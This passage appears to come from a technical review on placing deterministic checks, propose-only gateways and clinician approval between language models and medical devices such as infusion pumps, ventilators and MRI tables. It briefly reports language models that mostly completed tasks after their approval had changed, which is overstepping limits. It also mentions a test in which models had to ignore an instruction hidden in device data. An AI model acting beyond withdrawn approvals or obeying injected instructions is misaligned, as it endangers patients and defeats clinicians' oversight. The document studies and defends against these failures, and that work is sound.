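A call can match its schema and still set a pump too fast or move a scanner table at the wrong moment. Ordinary code between the model and the device can stop many such calls by checking each call against written rules and the device's current state. These checks are deterministic, meaning that the same call and device state always produce the same verdict.

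*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured the effect of such checks in a simulated airline booking system. The model received the airline's rules as text, but some functions carried out any well-formed call, even if it broke those rules. With GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, 78% of the failed tasks left wrong data in the system without any error message.

They then added four checks. Each one reads the booking data before a change and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. In one task, the customer gave a false time to get a cancellation that the rules did not allow. Models handled this correctly in at most 1 of 16 attempts without the checks and in all 16 with them, because the code used the booking data instead of the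 customer's claim.

The checks did not help in a simulated shop whose functions already rejected forbidden calls. A developer should therefore find out which limits a device already enforces and focus the checks on the rest.

### What the checks compare

A range check compares a value with a minimum and a maximum, such as 21 and 100 percent for oxygen. A rate-of-change check compares the new value with the current one:

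change = |new value − current value| / current value

Raising a patient's oxygen from 40 to 45 percent is a change of 12.5%. Raising it from 40 to 100 percent is a change of 150%, which may be a mistake even though both values are in range. A check on percentage change doesn't work for the first setting, because there is no current value to compare it with. Several small changes can also add up to a large one, so a developer may want to limit the total change over a period as well.

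A state check reads the device's condition. For an MRI table, it could reject any movement while a sequence is running. It could also add the requested distance to the current position, so that "50 outwards" fails if the table has only 20 millimetres of travel left. The reading has to be recent, because someone at the console may have since moved the table.

Some calls are dangerous only when combined with something else. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for laboratory robots that blocks a transfer if it would mix hydrochloric acid with bleach, the hazard in Alt's tests. On a medical device, a conflict check could reject a call to move the table if another call is still changing the slice position.

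Priority rules determine which instruction the software follows when two apply at once. "Stop" should take priority over every movement and cancel any waiting calls. Otherwise the table could stop and then start again when the software reached the next call in the queue.

### Limits in infusion pumps

Hospitals have long used checks like these in infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's vein. Early pumps let staff program only a rate in millilitres per hour. According to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, manufacturers added dose error reduction software at the end of the 20th century, and by 2002 the safety organisation ECRI would not recommend a smart pump without it.

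The software compares each setting with a drug library, which contains the hospital's standard concentrations and dose limits for each drug. The limits can differ between wards, so the software can reject a normal adult dose in a neonatal unit. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, describe three kinds of alert:

- At a hard limit, the pump refuses the setting, and the nurse cannot override the alert.
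- At a soft limit, the pump shows a warning, and the nurse can confirm the setting and continue.
- A single-step rate change alert appears when the new rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage. The nurse can override this alert too.

The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021) explains that staff can still get around a hard limit by programming the pump as a basic infusion, outside the library, where its limits do not apply. A developer who connects a language model to a pump should leave basic mode out of the action set, so that the model cannot bypass the limits when someone insists.

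#### When "fifteen" becomes "fifty"

People mishear numbers too. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) describes a case in which a nurse heard a physician's order for 15 mg of hydralazine, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as 50 mg. The overdose made the patient's heart race and blood pressure drop significantly. NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions* advises prescribers to say the number and then its digits, as in "fifty, five zero".

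In an invented example, a pump is running at 12 millilitres per hour. A clinician says, "Set the rate to fifteen," and the speech recogniser writes "fifty". The model correctly turns that text into a call for 50. The hospital has set a hard limit of 100 and a soft limit of 40, and the pump warns of any change greater than 100%.

| Check | Rule | 15 mL/h, as spoken | 50 mL/h, as transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
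| Schema | Any number from 1 to 999 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hard limit | Reject above 100 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Soft limit | Warn above 40 | Accepts | Warns |
| Rate of change | Warn above 100% | Accepts (25%) | Warns (317%) |

The schema allows any rate the pump can physically deliver, so it accepts both the intended rate and the mistaken 50 millilitres per hour. The hard limit also allows 50, because some patients need that rate. The soft limit triggers a warning, but the clinician has to read it to catch the error, and nurses override most of these warnings. The warning should therefore state the rate, "50 millilitres per hour", instead of only asking whether to continue.

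Other misheard numbers would pass more easily. If "thirteen" became "thirty", it would be within both limits, and only the rate-of-change check would produce a warning. If the pump had not yet started, that check would have no current rate to compare it with, and the error would go undetected. Catching the opposite mistake, "fifty" heard as "fifteen", would require a minimum limit.

#### How many errors the limits prevent

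Souza and colleagues analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. They counted about 426,000 "good catches", roughly three for every 100 infusions that used the library. Hard-limit alerts were the rarest kind but accounted for 68% of these, partly because every hard-limit alert counts as a good catch, while a soft alert counts only if the nurse changes the setting. The data do not show whether the original settings would have harmed anyone. All seven researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

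Evidence on whether smart pumps reduce errors overall is mixed. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites one study in which infusion-related drug errors fell by 80%. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018), observers inspected 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts and found errors in 10.3% of infusions with smart pumps and 10.8% of those without. The trusts had not assigned the pumps at random, so differences between wards and patients may have hidden some benefit.

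The kinds of error help explain the small difference. Of the 240 errors, 75 involved an infusion that nobody had properly ordered, and 11 involved the wrong drug, fluid or diluent. A rate limit doesn't detect either kind. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites an earlier study that found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong medications, and estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

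Checking a call against limits also depends on selecting the right library entry. In one of the English hospitals, a nurse had selected Hartmann's solution, but the bag contained ordinary saline. The rate was correct, so this did no harm, but the pump had checked it against the limits for a different fluid. If a language model chose the wrong drug from the library, its call would also be checked against the wrong limits and could pass them all.

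The Joint Commission cites an estimate that the pump software could prevent 28% of infusion errors. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* lists errors the software cannot detect by itself, including the wrong patient, medication or time.

A limit check accepts any value within its range, even one that is wrong for the patient, such as 30 millilitres per hour for someone who should receive 15. Setting narrower limits by ward or body weight helps, but a range that suits all the patients on a ward will still include values that are wrong for some of them.

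### A voice-controlled arm with three layers of checks

*Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely* (Muntean, Leba and Ionica, 2026) describes a voice-control system that combines several of these checks. The system controls a simulated human arm, which stands in for an exoskeleton or a prosthesis, and has nine commands. Four move the shoulder up, down, left or right, two move the elbow up or down, and one rotates the wrist. REST returns the whole arm to a resting position, and STOP freezes it.

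A small version of Whisper transcribes the speech. A phonetic repair step then replaces known transcription errors, changing "four arm" to "forearm", "herbo" to "elbow" and "cheese" to "cease". A language model with 44 million parameters, tiny by current standards, sorts the corrected text into one of the nine commands. It assigns a probability to each command and picks the highest instead of generating text, so it cannot output a command outside the nine, but it also picks one when none of them fits.

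A program called the Gatekeeper checks the result in three layers:

1. **Meaning:** the output must have the required fields, name one of the nine commands and have a confidence of at least 60%. The transcript must also contain enough relevant words.
2. **Movement:** the joint must stay within its range, which for raising the shoulder ends at 84 degrees. This layer also flags joint positions in which the shoulder becomes difficult to control.
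3. **Safety:** the arm must stay below a maximum speed and must not switch rapidly between opposite movements. STOP and REST take priority over everything else.

The priority rule belongs to the third layer but runs first. When the Gatekeeper rejects a command, the arm stays where it is, and the screen shows that the software has blocked the command.

#### "Stop moving the shoulder up"

The first version of the Gatekeeper had a design fault. It looked for stop words and movement words at the same time and gave neither precedence. The command "stop moving the shoulder up" contained both, so the Gatekeeper passed it to the classifier. The classifier had learned to associate "shoulder" and "up" with raising the shoulder, so it turned the command to stop into an upward movement.

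Muntean and colleagues tested 218 commands that combined a STOP or REST word with a movement. The first version of their system wrongly chose the movement in 25 of them (11.5%). The second version checks for STOP words and then REST words before the classifier runs, and acts as soon as it finds one. It made none of these errors on the same 218 commands.

That result follows almost automatically from the design, because a transcript with a listed stop word never reaches the classifier. The remaining risk is that the list lacks a stop word or the recogniser transcribes one incorrectly. A command such as "cut the movement" may still depend on the classifier, which labelled 40 of 200 written STOP phrases as REST. That mistake matters because REST moves the arm, which may be caught on something. The live tests included only five STOP commands, too few to show how reliably the system recognises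 them.

Giving REST absolute priority is also a problem because it lets the command skip the range check. Muntean and colleagues give REST a target of 0 degrees for every joint, but they list the elbow's minimum as 5 degrees. A priority command can safely skip range checks if it only freezes the device, but it needs its own checks if it causes movement.

#### Results from 14 speakers

Fourteen native Romanian speakers made 2,705 attempts to control the arm in English. The classifier chose a movement in 1,968 of them, the Gatekeeper blocked 646, and the priority rule handled the other 91. On average, the system accepted 76.7% of a speaker's inputs the first time, and individual rates ranged from 60% to 95%.

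The classifier's accuracy was 99.95% (1,846 of 1,847). Its one mistake was labelling "or update the elbow down" as an upward movement, perhaps because "update" begins with "up". But nobody had recorded what the speakers meant, so keyword rules inferred the intended command from the same transcript that the classifier received. If the recogniser had turned "down" into "up", the classifier's wrong label would have matched the rules and counted as correct. On 1,760 new written phrases, the classifier scored 96.4% and labelled 20 upward elbow movements as downward.

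The false-rejection rate has a similar limitation because it covers only transcripts that contained a clear command. The Gatekeeper blocked 38 of those 1,885 transcripts, or 2.02%. It blocked about 24% of all attempts, and some of those were valid commands that had been garbled in transcription. "Band the four more", for example, was probably "bend the forearm". Rejecting that text was correct, but the speaker still had to try again.

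Another 121 transcripts reached the classifier even though the keyword rules could not interpret them. Most lacked a clear direction, as in "Move the forearm". The classifier still assigned them a movement, and the Gatekeeper allowed it. A rule requiring exactly one direction would have stopped many of these.

68.2% of all attempts succeeded, counting only movements that the keyword rules could confirm. A simple program that accepted only exact phrases such as "shoulder up" would have succeeded in 3.9% of attempts. The gap shows the value of accepting flexible wording, but exact matching is a weak baseline because people had no reason to use those phrases.

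The simulated arm had no weight or momentum, and none of the speakers had an arm impairment. Muntean and colleagues planned a comparison with GPT-4o-mini but did not test a generative model. The range, speed and STOP rules could work the same way with such a model, because they do not depend on how the software interprets other commands, but the 99.95% accuracy applies only to the classifier they tested.

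### Why the model's confidence can't replace a check

The arm study shows one problem with letting a model skip some checks when it is very confident. The classifier's confidence stayed at 99.96%, so a 60% threshold would have rejected almost nothing, and commands without a direction passed along with the clear ones.

Large language models can also state their confidence as a number. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score:

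Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability of being right, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. A threshold that works for one model may therefore fail after an upgrade.

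Missing information can make a model's confidence less reliable. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from medical exam questions and added the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. The five models tested are now old. The newest, GPT-5, gave fairly accurate confidence estimates in a separate test that included a warning about incomplete information.

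The checks would still be needed even with better estimates. When the recogniser turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the model can correctly give a probability near 100% that the text asks for 50, because the error happened before the text reached it. Constrained decoding can also inflate a probability. In the earlier example about breathing rate, it raised the wrong function's probability from 3% to 75%, above the arm's 60% threshold.

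Low confidence can still be useful as an extra reason to question the clinician. High confidence should never exempt a call from a check.

### When a check is wrong

A deterministic check applies a bad rule as consistently as a good one. Reddy and colleagues compared their checks' decisions with the correct solutions. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it rejected a call, but the baggage check was right in only 2 of its 42 rejections. On a ventilator, a rule that inaccurate would repeatedly block settings the patient needed.

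Hospitals can test a set of limits for such faults before using it. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how a neonatal intensive care unit turned its own error reports into test cases for a pump's drug library. The limits also need maintenance. AHRQ PSNet's *Safety considerations for challenges when using smart infusion pumps* (2022) lists out-of-date libraries and missing dose limits among the causes of pump errors.

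A developer also has to decide what happens if a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through to avoid blocking valid requests. That may be acceptable for a booking, but a medical device should reject any movement or new setting that the software could not check. A "stop" command has to work even when a check crashes, so the code that handles it should not depend on the other checks.

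A model may not find a better call after a rejection. In one airline task, the same check repeatedly rejected the model's calls, and the model failed all five attempts. With a pump or a ventilator, the software should stop after a rejection and tell the clinician which rule the call broke.

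## Letting the model propose actions it cannot execute

A call can pass every check and still be wrong for the patient. The strictest design therefore does not connect the model's calls to the device's controls. The model can read the device's data and draft an action, called a proposal, which software records and checks. No proposal or other request from the model can change a setting or operate the device by itself.

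Gerlach and Fischer built a gateway that lets the model propose actions it cannot execute. The gateway connects devices that use the SDC standard to AI applications that use MCP, and they tested it with a simulated ventilator and a simulated patient monitor.

### What the model can read and call

The gateway gives the model read-only resources and dry-run functions. The resources contain the list of devices, their measurements and alarms, and references to the patient and location, but not the patient's medical record. A dry-run function checks an action as if it were about to happen, then reports the result without performing the action. Developers choose which actions have dry-run functions, and the model cannot call any of the device's other operations.

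Kasparick and Schlichting's *Medical DPWS* describes the two main kinds of control request that SDC devices accept. A set operation gives a setting a particular value. An activate operation starts a function on the device, such as adjusting a camera's white balance. The part of the gateway that communicates with devices can only find them and read their current state, so it can't send either kind of request.

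The gateway also translates the data. The simulated monitor reports a heart rate as the value 148 with the code 150456 and the internal label `metric.hr`. The gateway looks up the code and label in a mapping document, confirms that the unit is beats per minute, and adds the name `heart_rate` without changing the value. If the document doesn't contain a code, the gateway marks the measurement as unmapped, so the model has no name for it and should decline to interpret it. Software can check the document's format, but a person has to check that each code has the right medical name.

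### The no-execution property

Gerlach and Fischer describe their gateway as "safety-bounded", but they use the term in a narrow sense. It means that no request from the model leads the gateway to send a device operation. They test this property in the following form:

∀ q ∈ Q, ∀ d ∈ V: W(q) = 0 and S_post(d, q) = S_pre(d, q)

The symbol ∀ means "for every". Q is the set of requests the model can make through the gateway, and V is the set of devices being observed. W(q) is the number of set and activate operations that request q triggers. S_pre and S_post are the states of device d before and after the request. In words, whatever the model requests, the gateway sends no set or activate operations and every observed device stays in the same state.

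The first half of the formula, W(q) = 0, is the restriction. The second half applies only in a test where nothing else can change the device. On a real ward, a patient's heart rate could rise while the model was reading it, and the two states would differ even though the model had changed nothing.

Several parts of the software enforce it separately:

- The gateway rejects any configuration that turns on writing to devices.
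- Its device connection has functions only for finding devices and reading their state.
- The rules for each dry-run function, and the format of its reply, require that nothing has been executed.

This protection works even if the model doesn't refuse a harmful command. If someone persuaded the model to request 100 percent oxygen, the gateway would still have no way to send the setting. The protection can fail if someone tampers with the gateway's code or configuration, or if the model has another route to the device. For example, the model might be able to bypass the gateway if a developer also gave it a function for running any command on the computer.

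### A request for 45 percent oxygen

When a clinician says, "Set the inspired oxygen to 45 percent," the model calls `prepare_set_fio2` with the ventilator's identifier and the value 45. After confirming that the call matches the schema, the gateway makes these checks:

| Check | What the gateway needs to establish | A call it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The call names an approved device | One with an identifier that only resembles an approved one |
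| Range | The value is from 21 to 100 | A request for 15 percent |
| Freshness | The ventilator's data are recent and valid | One based on data older than the 5-second limit used in the tests |
| Policy | The rules allow the model to propose this action | One for an action that is not on the list |

The proposal passes, and the reply includes these fields:

```
{"requested_value": 45.0,
 "status": "accepted_dry_run",
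 "requires_human_approval": true,
 "executed": false}
```

A clinician who hears "accepted" might think the oxygen has changed, so the software should base the spoken reply on the `executed` field. For example, the reply could be, "I have prepared a change to 45 percent. The ventilator has not changed."

#### From proposal to approval

The accepted request can then enter an approval process. Its status changes from `proposed` to `policy_validated` and then to `pending_approval`. It ends as `approved`, `denied` or `expired`.

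The gateway stores each proposal with its device, operation, value, proposer, expiry time, and the versions of the rules and the device state. It also stores a hash of the device data, which is a short code calculated from the data. If the data change, so does the hash.

The version and the hash address a familiar problem in computer security, where a system checks something and then acts after it has changed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how this happens with AI agents. Suppose a ventilator is delivering 40 percent oxygen when the model proposes 45. Before anyone approves the proposal, the patient gets worse and a nurse raises the oxygen to 60 percent by hand. The model proposed a small increase, but carrying it out now would be a large reduction. The gateway would reject the proposal because the device state no longer matches the stored version.

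The expiry time protects against changes that the device data do not show. For example, a doctor might have examined the patient and chosen a different treatment while every ventilator reading stayed the same. Nobody should be able to approve the old proposal an hour later.

When a person approves a proposal, the gateway repeats the policy and state checks, and the approver cannot override a failed check. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) sets a similar rule for groups of AI agents. A person can authorise a new action or change a rule, but their approval does not make a failed check pass. A clinician who still wanted 45 percent would have to get a new proposal based on the current state or set the ventilator by hand.

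Tying a proposal to the whole device state could be impractical on a ventilator, because its measurements change so often that the proposal would expire before a clinician could read it. A developer would need to choose which values matter for each action. For an oxygen proposal, the current oxygen setting and the patient's blood oxygen might matter, but small changes in airway pressure might not.

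Even an approved proposal has no effect in this prototype. The gateway records the decision, and someone still has to change the ventilator.

### Testing the gateway

To test the no-execution property, Gerlach and Fischer added a counter that would record any attempt to send a device operation. They read 12 resources and made seven function calls, some of them invalid. The counter stayed at zero, and the simulated devices did not change. An automatic search of the 17 source files that handle the model's requests found no prohibited calls. These are good tests of a small piece of software, but they do not prove that the property holds in every possible run.

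The tests also included 14 sequences of events, such as missing data, updates arriving in the wrong order, and several alarms at once. All 14 had the expected outcome. Old updates did not replace newer ones, and the gateway rejected a proposal based on version 1 of the device state after version 2 had arrived.

Seven other cases tested the dry-run functions for oxygen, alarm acknowledgement, and positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure that remains in the lungs at the end of a breath. The gateway accepted the three valid proposals and rejected the other four. Another seven cases covered approval. Two proposals were approved, one was denied, three expired, and one was still waiting. No case led to a device operation.

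The prototype could also read data through the real SDC protocol, although only from simulated devices. It read all 15 snapshots from a program built with the same SDC software and all five from an independent one. It recognised seven of the 11 measurements from the first program and none of the 11 from the second, which used generic codes. A hospital therefore still has to map each device's codes, even when the devices share a protocol. Reading one snapshot and preparing it for the model took a little over a second.

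Each entry in the gateway's log contains a hash linked to the previous entry. When Gerlach and Fischer altered the first entry, the software detected the change and stopped adding entries. It could not detect someone deleting the latest entries, because that requires a copy of the newest hash stored elsewhere.

#### How well models understood the data

A model that can't change a setting can still mislead a clinician about an alarm. Gerlach and Fischer therefore tested five models on 28 tasks, running each task three times per model, which produced 420 answers. The tasks included finding active alarms, identifying out-of-date measurements, and ignoring an instruction hidden in the data. The models were small or older by current standards.

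The five models passed 414 of the 420 tests (98.6%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B passed all 84 of theirs. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS 20B passed 81 each, and each failed a different task all three times.

All six failures contained contradictory fields. GPT-OSS correctly wrote that no alarm was active but set `active_alarm` to true. GPT-4.1 mini did not follow the hidden instruction and gave the right address for the data, yet set `followed_injected_instruction` to true. A person reading GPT-OSS's answer would have understood it correctly, but software that read only `active_alarm` would have reported a false alarm. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous because it could hide a real alarm, so the software should take alarm status directly from the device.

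Gerlach and Fischer also tested how much the translated data helped GPT-4.1 mini. They gave it the same measurements in three forms:

| Form of the data | What the model received | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Device data, without a list of resource addresses | 63 of 84 |
| Generic | The data organised as resources, with their addresses | 75 of 84 |
| Enriched | The same resources with standard names and explanations from the mapping document | 81 of 84 |

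When given raw data, the model invented 15 resource addresses. Twelve of these were in ordinary tasks that required it to choose an address, and twelve is also the difference between the raw and generic scores. The improvement therefore came from giving the model a list of addresses to choose from.

The gain from generic to enriched data is also smaller than it looks. The six additional passes came from two tasks, each repeated three times. With the generic data, the model found the right alarms but wrote names such as "High Heart Rate" where the test required `heart_rate`. The enriched data supplied the exact names but made the input 45% longer. Exact names help if other software has to read the answer, but the additional passes aren't evidence that the model became better at recognising alarms.

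A program with no language model completed all 28 tasks correctly, and Gerlach and Fischer do not suggest replacing such programs with language models for simple questions. A language model could help when clinicians word their questions freely or ask about something nobody programmed for, but these tests did not measure that benefit.

#### What the tests leave out

Gerlach and Fischer used no physical devices or hospital network. The device states were artificial, and the models received only one style of prompt. No clinicians took part, so the tests could not show whether clinicians would review proposals carefully.

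The approval process also did not verify who was approving. The name field accepted any text, so anyone with access could have entered a doctor's name. This does no direct harm while approval has no effect. Before approval could change a ventilator's settings, the system would need to confirm the approver's identity and authority.

### When approved proposals can take effect

Adding a way to carry out approved proposals would remove the guarantee that no proposal is executed. The approval process would then have to prevent harm, and mistakes that previously produced only an incorrect record could change a patient's treatment.

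#### Approvals that become out of date

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often a correct approval becomes wrong before a system acts on it. They used five simulated non-medical systems, including a sensor network and software that assigns jobs to servers. When they rechecked each action against the system's state eight steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the initially correct approvals were no longer valid.

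Their solution estimates how long an approval will last:

time left = distance from the limit / average recent change per step

Each new change makes up 10% of the average, and the previous average makes up the other 90%. The method also sets a maximum time for an approval, so that it still expires when the reading has stopped changing.

In an invented example, a proposal to raise PEEP is acceptable only while airway pressure is no higher than 30 units. The pressure is now 26 and has recently changed by an average of 0.5 units per second. At that rate it could reach the limit in 8 seconds, so an approval should last about that long. If the clinician's approval takes 12 seconds to reach the ventilator, the software should not use it.

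With this method, the share of approvals that became invalid fell to between 0% and 1.8%. That share covers only the actions the method allowed, so blocking more actions can also lower it. The estimate can fail when conditions change suddenly. For example, a cough could raise the airway pressure much faster than the recent average suggests.

For simple device rules, repeating the check immediately before acting would be safer. Clinicians could still use the estimate to see how long they have to decide.

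#### Checking the approval as well as the device

Repeating the check on the device state is not enough. A doctor might approve 45 percent oxygen and then withdraw the approval before the ventilator receives the command. The ventilator's state would not have changed, so a check on the state's version would still pass.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines approval failures in software agents, using 17 security advisories from three products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action that the software carried out. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed. On a ward, the first kind of failure could involve software using an approval for one patient's ventilator to act on the ventilator at the next bed.

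His solution is to check at the moment of execution that the approval is still valid, that it covers this exact action, and that the facts it depends on are still true. The check and the action have to happen as one indivisible step, so nothing can change between them. If separate systems store the approvals and the device state, the approval system can issue a permission that expires quickly and works only once.

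A single approval must also meet all the conditions. Suppose a doctor approves a change when the ventilator's state is at version 7. The state moves to version 8, and a second doctor approves the same change but then withdraws the approval. A program that checks each condition separately could carry out the change because the first approval has not been withdrawn and the second matches version 8, even though neither approval meets both conditions.

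Santos-Grueiro reports that LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, two toolkits for building AI agents, carry out approved calls without rechecking the approval or the outside state, so developers can't assume that common tools will recheck them. In 23 test runs, LangChain's usual process made 28 changes that were no longer authorised. His added check blocked all of them. In a separate test, five language models were given the authorisation rule in their instructions. When an approval changed without notice, they mostly completed the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change.

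The software must also handle losing its connection partway through an action. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* requires a lasting record of each intended action and a way to repeat the action safely or compensate for it. Without the record, a gateway that restarted after a crash could not determine whether it had already sent the change.

#### Safeguards on the device

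Ideally, the device itself would make the last check, since it has the most recent information about its own state. SDC already provides a way to do this. Kasparick and Schlichting give the example of an operating table that two people can raise from different controls. If both ask for a small increase, the table may rise twice as far as either intended. The table can require every request to include the table's height when the request was sent, so that it can detect a request based on an old position.

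An SDC device can also require a second representation of each important value, calculated from the first. If the two do not match, the device rejects the request. This catches data corrupted in transit, but not a mistake by the model. If the model wrote 54 instead of 45, both representations would be 54 and would match.

These safeguards are optional, so a developer has to check whether a particular device uses them. The standard for external control of SDC devices is also unfinished. In October 2025, IEEE SA's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025) supported extending the project until the end of 2027. IHE's *Service-oriented Device Point-of-care Interoperability (SDPi)* (2026), a set of specifications for trial use, includes a profile for external control but lists that standard as a future one. ISO/IEEE (2024) point out that following the protocol does not by itself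 show that connected devices are safe together.

Gerlach and Fischer propose that developers first test read-only access on real SDC networks, and that clinicians then try approving proposals that have no effect. Carrying out approved actions would be a separate project, requiring verified identities, limited permissions and a check after each operation that the device did what the clinician approved.

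### Is a system that only proposes worth having?

A proposal saves little work when the clinician has already decided on the command. A doctor who asks for 45 percent oxygen has to wait for the model, review the proposal, and then set the ventilator by hand, which takes longer than turning the dial straight away. The design also does not help a surgeon who needs to adjust a device without touching it, which was the original reason for voice control.

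Proposals could be more useful when the system works out something the clinician had not yet decided. Hospitals have tested this with the BEACON Caresystem, which uses mathematical models of the patient's body instead of a language model. It advises on oxygen, pressure and other ventilator settings, but a clinician has to make each change. *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation* (Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues, 2024) compared it with usual care in a randomised trial of 112 intensive-care patients.

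Clinicians followed the advice within two hours on 88% of occasions, made no change on 9%, and did the opposite of at least part of the advice on 3%. These figures show that staff will use a system that can't act by itself, although these clinicians had extensive training and a 24-hour support line.

The trial did not find that the advice shortened treatment. Patients in the advice group spent a median of 10.1 days on the ventilator before they were successfully taken off it, compared with 9.5 days in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The advice group had 44 episodes of low blood oxygen, compared with 101 in the other group. But the trial stopped early because of the COVID-19 pandemic, with fewer than half of the planned patients, and it compared many outcomes. The reduction in low-oxygen episodes therefore needs confirmation in a larger trial.

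The advice probably did not reduce the number of tasks for staff. They changed the oxygen setting by hand a median of 9.6 times a day with the system and 4.5 times without it. The system may have helped by getting them to attend more closely to the patient.

BEACON calculates its advice from measurements of the individual patient, so its advice is easier to verify than a language model's, which would need the same trust. For now, the best use of a propose-only system may be to test a model before giving it any control. A hospital could record what the model proposes during ordinary care and compare it with what clinicians do, and no wrong proposal would reach the ventilator.

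## Clinician confirmation, override and emergency stop

Once software can carry out an approved call, the clinician's approval is the last check before the device moves or changes a setting. Its usefulness depends on what the clinician sees or hears, what they have to do, and what happens if they do nothing.

### Ways to keep a clinician in charge

Suppose a physician asks for an MRI table to move 50 millimetres out. A developer could involve the physician in any of these ways:

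| Pattern | What the physician sees or hears | What they must do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back and approval | "Table out, 50 millimetres. Confirm?" | Approve that call | The call expires and the table stays still |
| Separate physical control | The prepared movement on a screen | Hold down a pedal or button | The table stays still |
| Preview of the effect | A picture of where the table will end up | Compare it with the patient, then approve | The call expires and the table stays still |
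| Confirmation for riskier actions only | A read-back for a table movement, but none for a change to the display | Approve the table movement | The display changes, but the table stays still |
| Right to interrupt | An announcement that the table is about to move | Object in time | The table moves |

If the system acts unless a clinician interrupts, it treats silence as approval. That is reasonable for dimming a light, because the surgeon will see the change and can reverse it. It is a poor way to control a patient table, because the table would move even if the physician was distracted or the system failed to detect an objection.

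A read-back has to include the value, as a pump warning does. A spoken approval passes through the same speech recogniser as the command, and an "okay" meant for a nurse could sound like consent. Software could instead require a phrase that names the action, such as "confirm table", or a button press.

Surgeons already use foot switches to trigger the risky functions of drills, high-frequency devices and X-ray C-arms, which leaves both hands free (Janß, Vitting and colleagues, *Intraoperative Workflow Optimization by Using a Universal Foot Switch*). With a voice system, the surgeon could choose and set up a function by speaking, then still trigger it with the foot switch. If the device runs only while the switch is pressed, lifting the foot stops it.

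A preview helps most with mistakes of direction. The University of Florida's C-arm simulator can show a movement before making it. With a similar picture for the MRI scanner, a clinician would notice a slice moving towards the wrong end of the patient much more easily than from three coordinates. But a preview shows only what the software has data about, so it would not show an infusion line caught on the table.

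### The MRI scanner's confirmation step

Chen and colleagues added a confirmation step to their MRI system because radiologists were worried about transcription errors and the model making things up. When the step is on, the model has to explain what it intends to do and wait for explicit approval before it calls a function. The step is an instruction in the model's prompt, which the team changed to turn the step on or off.

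Chen and colleagues turned confirmation off for all the measured tests and demonstrated it only in a video, so the 93.3% success rate for spoken commands was measured without it. The tests didn't measure how many wrong calls a physician would have caught, or how much time the extra exchange would have taken. Chen and colleagues expect confirmation to raise the success rate. It could do so when the model has chosen the wrong table position, but not when the system never heard the command. For "stop", confirmation would add a second exchange to a delay that was already between 5 and 10 seconds.

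The physician may also miss part of an explanation. To save time during continuous use, the team let the system cut off its explanation of one action to start its next response. GPT-4o could also give a reason and generate a function call in the same output. Unless other software delays the call, the scanner may begin to act while the physician is still listening to the reason.

A gate in ordinary code would hold it back:

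1. The model generates a call, such as `moveTable` with a distance of 50 millimetres outwards.
2. The gate looks up `moveTable` in a list of functions that need approval and stores the call.
3. The gate builds the read-back from the stored values, using a fixed sentence for each function.
4. The physician presses a button within, say, 10 seconds. Otherwise the gate deletes the call.
5. The gate repeats its checks on the scanner's state and sends the stored call.

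The model can't skip the fourth step, because its only connection to the scanner runs through the gate. The third step matters almost as much. If the physician says "towards the head" but the model generates a call towards the feet, the model's own explanation may still give the direction as "head", while a sentence built from the call would give it as "feet".

A developer can also check a gate by reading the code and confirming that every route to `moveTable` passes through the approval, but can test a prompt only by running trials and counting failures. If a model asked for approval in all n trials, the true rate of skipped confirmations could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 1% after 300 trials. A new version of the model would need new trials. There is already reason to doubt prompts, because the models in Santos-Grueiro's tests had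 an authorisation rule in their instructions and mostly carried on after an approval had changed without notice.

Neither design prevents a physician from approving a wrong call.

### Whether clinicians catch the mistakes

People tend to accept automated recommendations even when other information contradicts them, which is known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

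| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

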